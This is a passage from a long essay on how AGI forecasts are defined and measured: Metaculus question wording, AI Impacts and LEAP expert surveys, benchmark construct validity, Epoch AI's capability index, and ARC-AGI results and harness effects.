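People who wrote AI questions around 2019 kept running into problems of this sort. They called one of them a "trivial pathway", meaning that the outcome depends mainly on something other than the difficulty the question is supposed to be about. Their example was a question on when an AI without hand-written knowledge of the game would play Angry Birds better than any human. The game is interesting because a player must predict how objects will fall and plan several shots ahead. But few people entered the annual competition for Angry Birds programs, and results had got worse in some years. A good forecaster would therefore have thought more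 about whether anyone with enough money and skill would try than about the physics.

Ambiguity is a simpler fault. A term such as "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge" can mean several things, and so can Anthony's "reliably pass", since he doesn't say how many times a system must pass. A question is underspecified when its rules don't cover something that could happen. For instance, a question might resolve when a journal article finds that software recognises speech better than people do, yet have no rule for an article that finds this for business meetings but not for most other settings.

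The Loebner item has this fault too, because the organisers discontinued the contest after 2019, when they ran it without judges. Anthony's phrase "of the type that would win" lets a similar test count, though somebody still has to decide what is similar. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* did not allow a similar test. Its five forecasters gave a median of 2031, and it resolved as "Ambiguous".

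Other questions go wrong when an unintended event satisfies them. One tournament question asked about a deadly incident in the South China Sea, and a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have counted. Questions can also use badly chosen thresholds. A question on when machines could do 100% of jobs might stay unresolved for decades because of one unusual occupation, while a threshold of 99.999% might give a very different date. Some questions also give forecasters a reason to be dishonest. A forecaster asked whether the world will end in a given year gets the best score by always entering the lowest probability allowed, because nobody will be left to score her forecast if the world does end.

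When nobody runs a test, experts can judge what would happen if someone did. A question about AI on a high school mathematics exam could resolve Yes in three ways: if a model scored 70%, if a panel thought it 95% likely that a competent laboratory could build such a model, or if a panel was 95% confident that a result on another benchmark was equally impressive. The answer then depends much less on who is interested in running the test, but forecasters must again guess what the judges will decide.

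### The stronger question

Metaculus has a second checklist for "general AI", without the word "weakly". By March 2026, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, average at least 90% on MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering many subjects), and score 90% on interview-level programming problems. The weak question covers tasks that a typical graduate finds easy, while the strong question covers tasks that at least some humans can do.

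Several of the differences seem to be fixes. The strong question describes its own Turing test instead of pointing to a contest that no longer exists. Judges must ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. A single success is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed, which removes the doubt about "reliably". A longer test with pictures and sound also gives judges more ways to find a weakness. Manifold's *AGI When?* quotes Metaculus's view of what a high-quality test demands: wide knowledge, mastery of language, common sense, reasoning at least as good as a human's, and great skill at deception, the only one that seems out of place in a definition of intelligence.

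The strong question replaces a video game with the physical work of assembling a model car, and one school subject with the dozens in MMLU. The procedure changes too. In a copy of the strong question on Manifold, a majority vote of the author and two experts can resolve the question by itself, as well as settle disputes. The vote could help if a system could obviously do everything on the list but nobody had arranged the tests.

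The conjunction problem remains, and the slowest item may now be the robotics task. Leading language models reached about 90% on MMLU by 2024, but whether their strengths carry over to robotics was still an open question in July 2026, when Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave several models control of simulated bodies, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. If an AI could do every office job but couldn't assemble the car, the strong question would stay open. This is reasonable if general intelligence includes skilled use of hands, but the question's resolution date would be the wrong one for an economist who wants to know about office work.

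### How the forecasts have moved

Neither question had resolved by 26 October 2026, when someone archived Metaculus's list. The median for the weak question was then 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The strong question had a median of 8 November 2030, with a middle half from March 2028 to October 2036. In a copy of Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* from after 10 November, the strong question's median was earlier, at 15 April 2030.

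By 26 October, the start of the weak question's middle half had already passed. Some of the forecasts of past dates may just not have been updated, but a forecaster could also choose a past date because they thought that a qualifying system already existed and that people would recognise it later.

Earlier copies of the two questions show how much the medians have changed:

| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
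|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A little over two years away | About ten years away |
| Around January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The 2023 figures come from Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), and the January 2025 figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In 2022, the median forecast for weak AGI had been as late as October 2042, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so it moved earlier by more than 16 years in about twelve months.

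The weak median was roughly two years away in March 2023, and again in January 2025, October 2025 and June 2026. AI systems improved greatly over those three years, but the expected date moved back almost as fast as time passed. Forecasters may have thought the tests were within reach and kept expecting someone to run them soon. They may also have underestimated the adversarial Turing test, or new forecasters may have read the rules more strictly than earlier ones. We can't tell which from the medians alone.

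### What are people forecasting?

Leong suggested that the 2023 forecast might be a "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning a signal clear enough to make people act. Critics on the same forum replied to such claims that the forecast covers only the question's four listed criteria, not weak AGI. All four tasks are short, so a system could pass them and still be useless for a job that takes weeks. A system could also transform the economy while the question stayed open because chatbots refuse to impersonate people.

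Defenders answered that the tasks are so different that one system able to do all of them would have to be general. The critics correctly pointed out that the rules require one system but don't forbid training it specifically for the four tasks. The defenders could still say that nobody had built a system that way, so a general-purpose model was more likely to pass. That is a fair guess about how the question will resolve, but it depends on developers' lack of interest in the prize rather than on the criteria.

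Some forecasters read the list closely but disagreed about which item mattered most. The forum post on the Loebner prize said it was hard to imagine how the community could be right to give a 25% chance of success by July 2024. The question was still open after that date. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on No because of Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system rule. Others have pointed to the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Two people could therefore give the same date even if one was forecasting progress in conversation and the other progress on an Atari game.

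A third Metaculus question gives some reason to think that many forecasters don't have the criteria in mind. It asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and in October 2026 the median was 28.1. Adding this to the weak question's median gives January 2030, ten months before the strong question's median. Taken literally, these medians imply that superintelligence will arrive before an AI that can assemble a model car and pass some exams. A year earlier, the same sum gave July 2030, almost three years before the strong median. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. But the figures would make sense if those people pictured "weak AGI" as something much more impressive than a system that passes four tests.

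Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve when the strong question does. It will resolve No if the market's creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets the strong question's criteria AGI, and Yes if that seems absurd. The creator will mainly consider whether the system has fundamental limitations that would stop it from running a company, developing medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war, or only lacks the scale and resources. In doubtful cases, the creator may average the opinions of a few AI safety researchers.

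The market stood at 76%, which suggests its traders expected the checklist to be complete before AGI arrived. The number deserves little weight because only a handful of people had traded, using tiny amounts of play money. They were also predicting one person's reaction, perhaps years in advance. Still, a trader who expects a system to pass all the tests by 2030 can use the market to bet that the system won't deserve to be called AGI.

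## Survey wording: one milestone, several dates

Survey writers usually describe a milestone in a sentence or two, rather than with a checklist, and leave respondents to picture it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, has surveyed machine learning researchers this way since 2016. In its 2023 survey, two descriptions of what looks like the same milestone produced dates 69 years apart.

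### Two definitions and two formats

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues emailed about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Of the people whose addresses worked, 15% responded. There were 2,778 respondents, compared with 738 in the 2022 survey and 352 in the 2016 survey. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when AI of this kind would arrive.

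Some respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions cover what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

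The researchers also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents got fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half got fixed years and gave the chance that it would be feasible within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers:

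| What respondents gave | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The question format alone makes a large difference. In the "every task" column, the median respondent asked for years expected a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave only a 30% chance over the same period. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each format, the 50% point was 17 years away for respondents who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities.

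To get a single date for each definition, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. These are the dates that people quote from the surveys:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

2047 and 2116 are therefore not medians in the sense of the middle respondent's answer. Adamczewski gets 2073 when he merges the two definitions and takes the median of the curves instead of the mean.

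AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 round as the most recent large expert survey.

### Why full automation comes later

If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Survey respondents nevertheless gave full automation a later date. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know what causes it.

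Respondents may give a later date for occupations than for tasks because they see a real difference between the two. A surgeon performs procedures, but she also decides which ones a patient needs and deals with whatever goes wrong. A researcher who had this in mind would stand by the later date even after seeing both of her answers. But looking after a surgical patient from start to finish is also a task, and the definition says "every task", so the researcher would have to be using a narrower idea of a task than the question does.

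Another explanation is that the two wordings make respondents think of different things. "Task" may suggest something short that a computer can do on a screen, like a benchmark item, while "occupation" suggests a person losing a job. In a preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that respondents might have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or might have thought full automation required employers to adopt the machines. If so, the gap should shrink when the question rules out these misreadings more forcefully.

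One result counts against the suggestion about physical work. Before forecasting full automation, respondents named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77). Healthcare, where surgeons and nurses work with their hands, came third, but management and the arts completed the top five. If respondents had seen manual work as the main obstacle, they would presumably have named more builders and plumbers.

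The suggestion about adoption is more plausible. In their review, Sarma and colleagues write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Language models drafted most of the review, but human researchers checked it. If they missed this misreading while checking carefully, some respondents probably made it during a 16-minute survey.

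Adamczewski found another hint in the spread of answers that some respondents were forecasting feasibility and others adoption. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities of full automation formed two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%, while the probabilities of high-level machine intelligence never split so sharply. But the same clusters would appear if everyone read the question correctly and disagreed strongly about AI.

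The third explanation is that many respondents had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares the result to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. In his view, respondents knew these were the same people, but those without a firm opinion reacted to the word they saw. He thinks AI researchers who had never considered the question did much the same.

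The effect of the answer format supports this, because the milestone is the same whether the question asks for years or probabilities. The 206 respondents who gave probabilities that fell over time also support it. Their answers can't be right, because anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20, and Grace and colleagues removed them. But instability can't be the whole explanation. If the answers were only noisy, the errors would tend to cancel out over hundreds of people, and the gap would sometimes have gone the other way. It has had the same direction in all three surveys and in both formats, so something about the occupation question must push answers later.

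### What the data can tell apart

The occupation and task questions differed in two other ways, one of which is that only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This seems unlikely to explain the gap. The median chance was 50% within 40 years for every task, assuming no disruption, and 10% within 50 years for every occupation, without that assumption. If both questions described the same event, respondents would have to think the chance of avoiding disruption was at most 20%, because 20% of 50% is 10%. Comparing medians from different groups is crude, but it is hard to believe that AI researchers were this pessimistic when 68% of them thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones.

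The other difference looks more important. People who forecast full automation had just forecast when four particular occupations would become automatable: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. The combined dates for surgeons and AI researchers were later than the date for machines that could do every task, so asking about a single demanding job is enough to produce the contradiction. Thinking about a particular job may remind people of difficulties that "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

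None of this shows whether any individual respondent was inconsistent. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants got the task question and others the occupation question, so no one answered both. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to give the same people both questions in random order, show them any gap between their answers, and see whether they defended it, said they had misread a question, or changed a date. Smaller experiments could remove the four occupations or add the sentence about disruption, one change at a time.

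Adamczewski found that people report the task date far more often than the occupation date, and he recommends merging the two into one estimate so that nobody can pick the date they prefer. Merging makes sense if both questions are about the same event, but if respondents were picturing two different events, the merged date of 2073 isn't a forecast of either one.

### Forecasts of narrow tasks

More specific milestones should leave less room for interpretation. The 2023 survey included 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and building a website that takes payments. Each respondent forecast four of them. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. This avoids the problem with Montezuma's Revenge, where the date depends on whether anyone runs the test, but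 it requires someone to judge what a laboratory could have done.

Alexander graded 32 of the tasks in 2023, with help from other judges, and compared the results with the median forecasts from the first two surveys. Four of them show the pattern:

| Task | First feasible | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
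| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | not by 2023 | 2020 | 2024 |

The median forecasts from 2016 look good in aggregate. Six tasks became feasible earlier than the median and six later, including tasks that were overdue. Levermore (2023), who scored the same survey separately, judged that ten tasks had become feasible when the medians implied nine. But the probabilities behind those medians had a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

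The 2022 forecasts were much worse. Alexander counted nine tasks as achieved, all before their median dates. Some had been feasible before the survey began, but the researchers had kept them so that the list would match the one from 2016. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and completed five of the tasks almost immediately. The median forecasts for those five had been between four and ten years.

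Alexander's explanation is that respondents were choosing a distance from the present that sounded right for a hard but possible problem, rather than forecasting a date. "About six years" therefore came out as 2022 in one survey and 2028 in the next. The data support a weaker version of this, because the typical task's date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys.

Some of the apparent errors may again come from the wording. The judges counted the poker task as achieved because a program called Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series champion, in 2019. A respondent who knew all about Pluribus could still have given a later date because she thought winning the World Series meant outlasting thousands of entrants in a tournament. Wording can hardly explain the errors on the essay task, which was described plainly enough.

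Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for machines that could do every task moved 14 years earlier, while the dates for 15 of the 18 individual tasks in both surveys moved later. These shifts can be consistent, because the hardest tasks determine when machines can do all of them. But they suggest that respondents didn't reach the general date by considering particular tasks and estimating when machines would be able to do the last one.

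### Letting a later panel decide

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, including time spent writing down their reasons. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI development by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer, and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

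No statistic will show which scenario came true, so the institute will decide by a vote in December 2030, when panel members will choose the scenario that best matches what happened. In 2025, respondents forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution, because the answer depends on what a group of people agree on rather than on a measurement. Asking people what others will say is also a known way to get more honest answers on sensitive subjects.

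The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), criticised the question's wording and the presentation of the results, and in the discussion that followed noticed that the figures might not be probabilities. A forecast of the share of a panel that will choose a scenario is not the probability of that scenario, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is not a 55% chance that she will win.

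titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, took up Bouchard's point and separated three questions that the report had mixed up:

- How likely is progress to be rapid? The main text presented the results as answers to this.
- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? A footnote described the question this way.
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? This is what the experts had been asked.

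The answers can differ even for someone who reasons perfectly. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The share she should expect is an average of the two, weighted by her probabilities:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

She should answer 36%, the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes, because the institute scores answers by squared error and that average has the lowest expected penalty. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely outcome. Probably few panellists worked this out during a long survey.

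We can also run the calculation backwards to see what an expert who answered 23% believed about AI:

| Share she expects if progress is rapid | Share she expects if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The original report was right only in the first case, where the panel is unanimous and never wrong.

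### The correction and what it left open

The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in three places. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately but doesn't show how the panellists understood it. The description of the scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to forecast. One of the panel's superforecasters, David Mathers, said publicly that he had misread the question. If the institute could mix up the three versions, other panellists probably did too, so the 23% is likely a mixture of answers to different questions.

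Karger, replying for the institute, defended the format with the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his colleagues will say produces a forecast that the institute can score and that doesn't depend on his own verdict. titotal agreed that scoring matters but replied that one question can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from her view of the panel. Someone who expects a 50% share may think rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will recognise it, or she may think the panellists will answer at random. titotal would ask for the forecaster's own probability as well as a scorable forecast of the panel's vote.

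Karger also objected that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this, and it is a fair reply to anyone who would dismiss the whole panel over one question out of 18. But only a few of those questions were about AI progress in general, and this one was the most likely to be quoted on its own.

In a comment under titotal's post, Bouchard separately complained that the list of scenarios had no option for progress slower than "slow". Bouchard thought the "slow" scenario had less than a 0.1% chance of coming true by 2030. The Metaculus community's median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, though that question set stricter conditions. Someone who expected much less progress than the "slow" scenario described would still have to predict votes for it, since it was the closest match. The label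 "slow" may also have led panellists to treat that scenario as the least progress that could happen.

Other people in the discussion had read the same three and a half pages as Bouchard and thought AI had already come close to the slow scenario. One reader may count a robot as able to load a dishwasher if it succeeds in a demonstration, while another wants it to work every day in an ordinary kitchen. Readers may also differ on whether the listed abilities are everything the AI can do or a few examples out of thousands. Bouchard added that two panellists can therefore write down the same percentage and mean completely different things by it.

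Leaving the decision to a later panel doesn't remove this problem, because the voters in 2030 will have to interpret the scenarios too. If half of them require reliable performance and half accept a demonstration, they could watch the same robots and vote for different scenarios. A forecaster who predicted that split exactly would get an excellent score, but we still wouldn't know what she expected the robots to be able to do.

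## Construct validity: when a score shows an ability

A benchmark leaves less room for argument than a panel vote because it has a scoring rule, but the rule doesn't establish what the score shows. Psychologists had the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Two members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the committee's main new idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. It was a way to defend a test when there is nothing certain to check it against.

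### Kinds of evidence

A test has content evidence if its tasks are a fair sample of everything the tester cares about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The contest bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A language model's score on AIME problems therefore doesn't predict how well it will do with large numbers, which are harder for such models.

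Criterion evidence comes from comparing scores with something outside the test. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, an employer tests applicants with wooden blocks and cares only whether the scores predict who will do the job well. For an AI coding benchmark, a researcher could check whether models with higher scores write more code that real software projects accept.

Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same ability. Researchers usually also look for discriminant evidence, which is weaker agreement between tests of different abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in BBQ, a test of social bias whose accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other tests of bias. One BBQ item tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is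 strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model may choose John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly.

Construct validity matters most when nobody accepts any one criterion as definitive. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate with sweaty palms after bad exam news, friends' ratings of tenseness and results on an older anxiety test, but hardly at all with social class or career plans. No single result proves that the test measures anxiety, but together they support that reading and count against the rival reading that it measures academic ambition.

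Cronbach and Meehl wanted to know how valid a test is, not just whether it is valid. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which is irrelevant to creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity, that suggests at least 36% of the variation is relevant. The share that reflects creativity is then between 36% and 84%.

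They also point out that people can validate a test together only if they mean much the same thing by the construct. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Two forecasters who mean different things by AGI have the same problem, and more test results won't help until they notice the difference.

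### Tests made for people

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people", and the evidence that supports most exams also comes from people. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually also remember what a client told her last month and admit when she doesn't know something. Examiners don't need to test these abilities, because people who finish law school nearly always have them. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023 even though it had no lasting memory of earlier conversations and often made up facts. Its score was evidence of legal knowledge but not of the other abilities a lawyer needs.

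Examiners also rarely ask the same question in several wordings, because a pupil who can answer one version can nearly always answer the others. Bean and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so a single version of each question tests a model less thoroughly than it tests a pupil.

The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that AI may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults. Researchers disagree about how many separate abilities language models have, and different analyses of the models' scores have found one, two or three. The blog attributes this mainly to changes in which models were available to study. A new training method could change the pattern again.

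### What benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues examined how far the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A small language model screened out the clearly unsuitable ones, leaving 522, from which 29 experts chose 445 for full review.

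| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the score measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the benchmarks that defined what they measure, 47.8% used a definition that is open to dispute, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted one.

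These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, probably including some that forecasters follow closely.

A benchmark can also be valid for one purpose and not another. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and judged it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems but less convincing as evidence of logical reasoning. Models also did noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same type, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training.

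Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable results. Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked the models so similarly that there was little reason to treat these as two abilities. A shared answer format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. When the researchers sorted the benchmarks into just two formats, those marked by an AI judge and all others, a shared subject no longer predicted similar rankings.

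### Scores that rise together

The difficulty of telling knowledge from reasoning could also help forecasters. If most scores depend on one general ability, the fall of almost any benchmark is some evidence about the rest.

Epoch AI compared the model rankings from fewer than twenty benchmarks, using a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Because the scores agree so well, Epoch AI combines them in its Capabilities Index, which now covers 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models that have taken several of them. The index allows comparisons between models released so far apart that no single benchmark is useful for both. On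 its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Part of this agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary are closely correlated because both increase with age, but within a class of ten-year-olds, height is a poor guide to vocabulary. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A high correlation over six years therefore doesn't show that the best of this month's models will be the best at everything.

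Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an attempt to separate the common ability from the other differences in scores. A single component accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and every benchmark contributed to it in the same direction. A second, much weaker component was higher for models that were good at using computers to complete tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

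The large component has two possible explanations. In what the article calls the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers have the money and the customers to work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The article treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and this hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics.

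A benchmark's fall means different things in the two worlds. In the deep world, a model that suddenly improves at mathematics has probably also improved at tasks that nobody has tested. In the contingent world, the improvement may show only that a developer paid for training in mathematics. A forecaster could predict every score correctly without knowing which world she was in.

The common component in benchmark scores is evidence that modern models aren't narrow the way chess programs are. It also helps forecasters guess how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on. But the data contain only benchmark scores, so they can't show how well the component predicts a model's usefulness in an office or a laboratory. If answer format affects rankings as much as Desai and colleagues found, some of what the benchmarks share may be skill at taking tests. Checking this would require criterion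 evidence, such as records of how well different models did the same paid work.

The article also suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't prepared for and checking whether it fits the common pattern. But its author sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data. And benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention, so the unusual tests people hear about are not a fair sample.

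### Gaps in the record over time

Forecasters usually care about change over several years, which is harder to measure than differences between today's models. Costa audited 62 systems, which supplied the 71 results discussed earlier, and found three bottlenecks.

The first problem is missing data. Many forecasts assume that ability grows with training compute, the computing power used to train a system. Only seven of the 62 systems had public figures for both training compute and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no estimate of training compute. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had an estimate, but none had a time horizon. The gaps result from what companies choose to publish, so they are unlikely to be random.

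Revising a test can also change the measured rate of progress. When METR revised its task set, seven systems had results on both versions. Each doubling of a system's time horizon on the old version corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one. An ability that doubled every six months by the old measure would therefore double about every five months by the new one, although the systems were the same. With only seven systems, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4.3 to 5.9 months. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in the slope relating the two versions would take 31 systems with results on both.

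The last bottleneck is the dependence on METR described earlier. Nobody can estimate the bias in one group's tasks without a comparable series from another group, though Costa doesn't criticise METR's work.

Costa used only public information, and companies may know much more about their own systems. But when outside forecasters extend a trend line from one version of a test to the next, they are also guessing how the two versions compare.

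### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks show how much can depend on such a guess. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules are new to the solver and require only basic ideas such as objects and counting. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar, rather than how much it already knows. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmarks, similarly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does.

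In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the benchmark, Chollet speculated that a program with human-level scores could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. He based this partly on the fact that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at other mental work. That argument applies a correlation found in people to machines. Chollet warned that his claims might turn out to be wrong, as earlier hopes about chess had been.

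| Version | Task | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Find the rule behind pairs of grids | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with more complex rules | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Find the aim and rules of a game by playing it | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

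Scores on the first version rose from 0% to 5% in four years and then to 87.5% within months. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet called o3's result "surprising and important" and wrote that the model could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public practice tasks. The model scored 75.7% within the official spending limit and used 172 times as much computing power to reach 87.5%. Chollet also wrote that passing the test didn't amount to AGI. He thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent new tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

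ARC-AGI-2, the second version, lasted less than two years. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which required programs to run offline on limited hardware, scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). A year later four teams passed 85%, and the winner reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an openly available language model. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices rather than to any single one. Some of that score therefore reflects the engineer's skill in preparing the model for this competition.

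### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. An adapter for OpenAI's models also keeps their earlier reasoning and compresses it when the history gets long.

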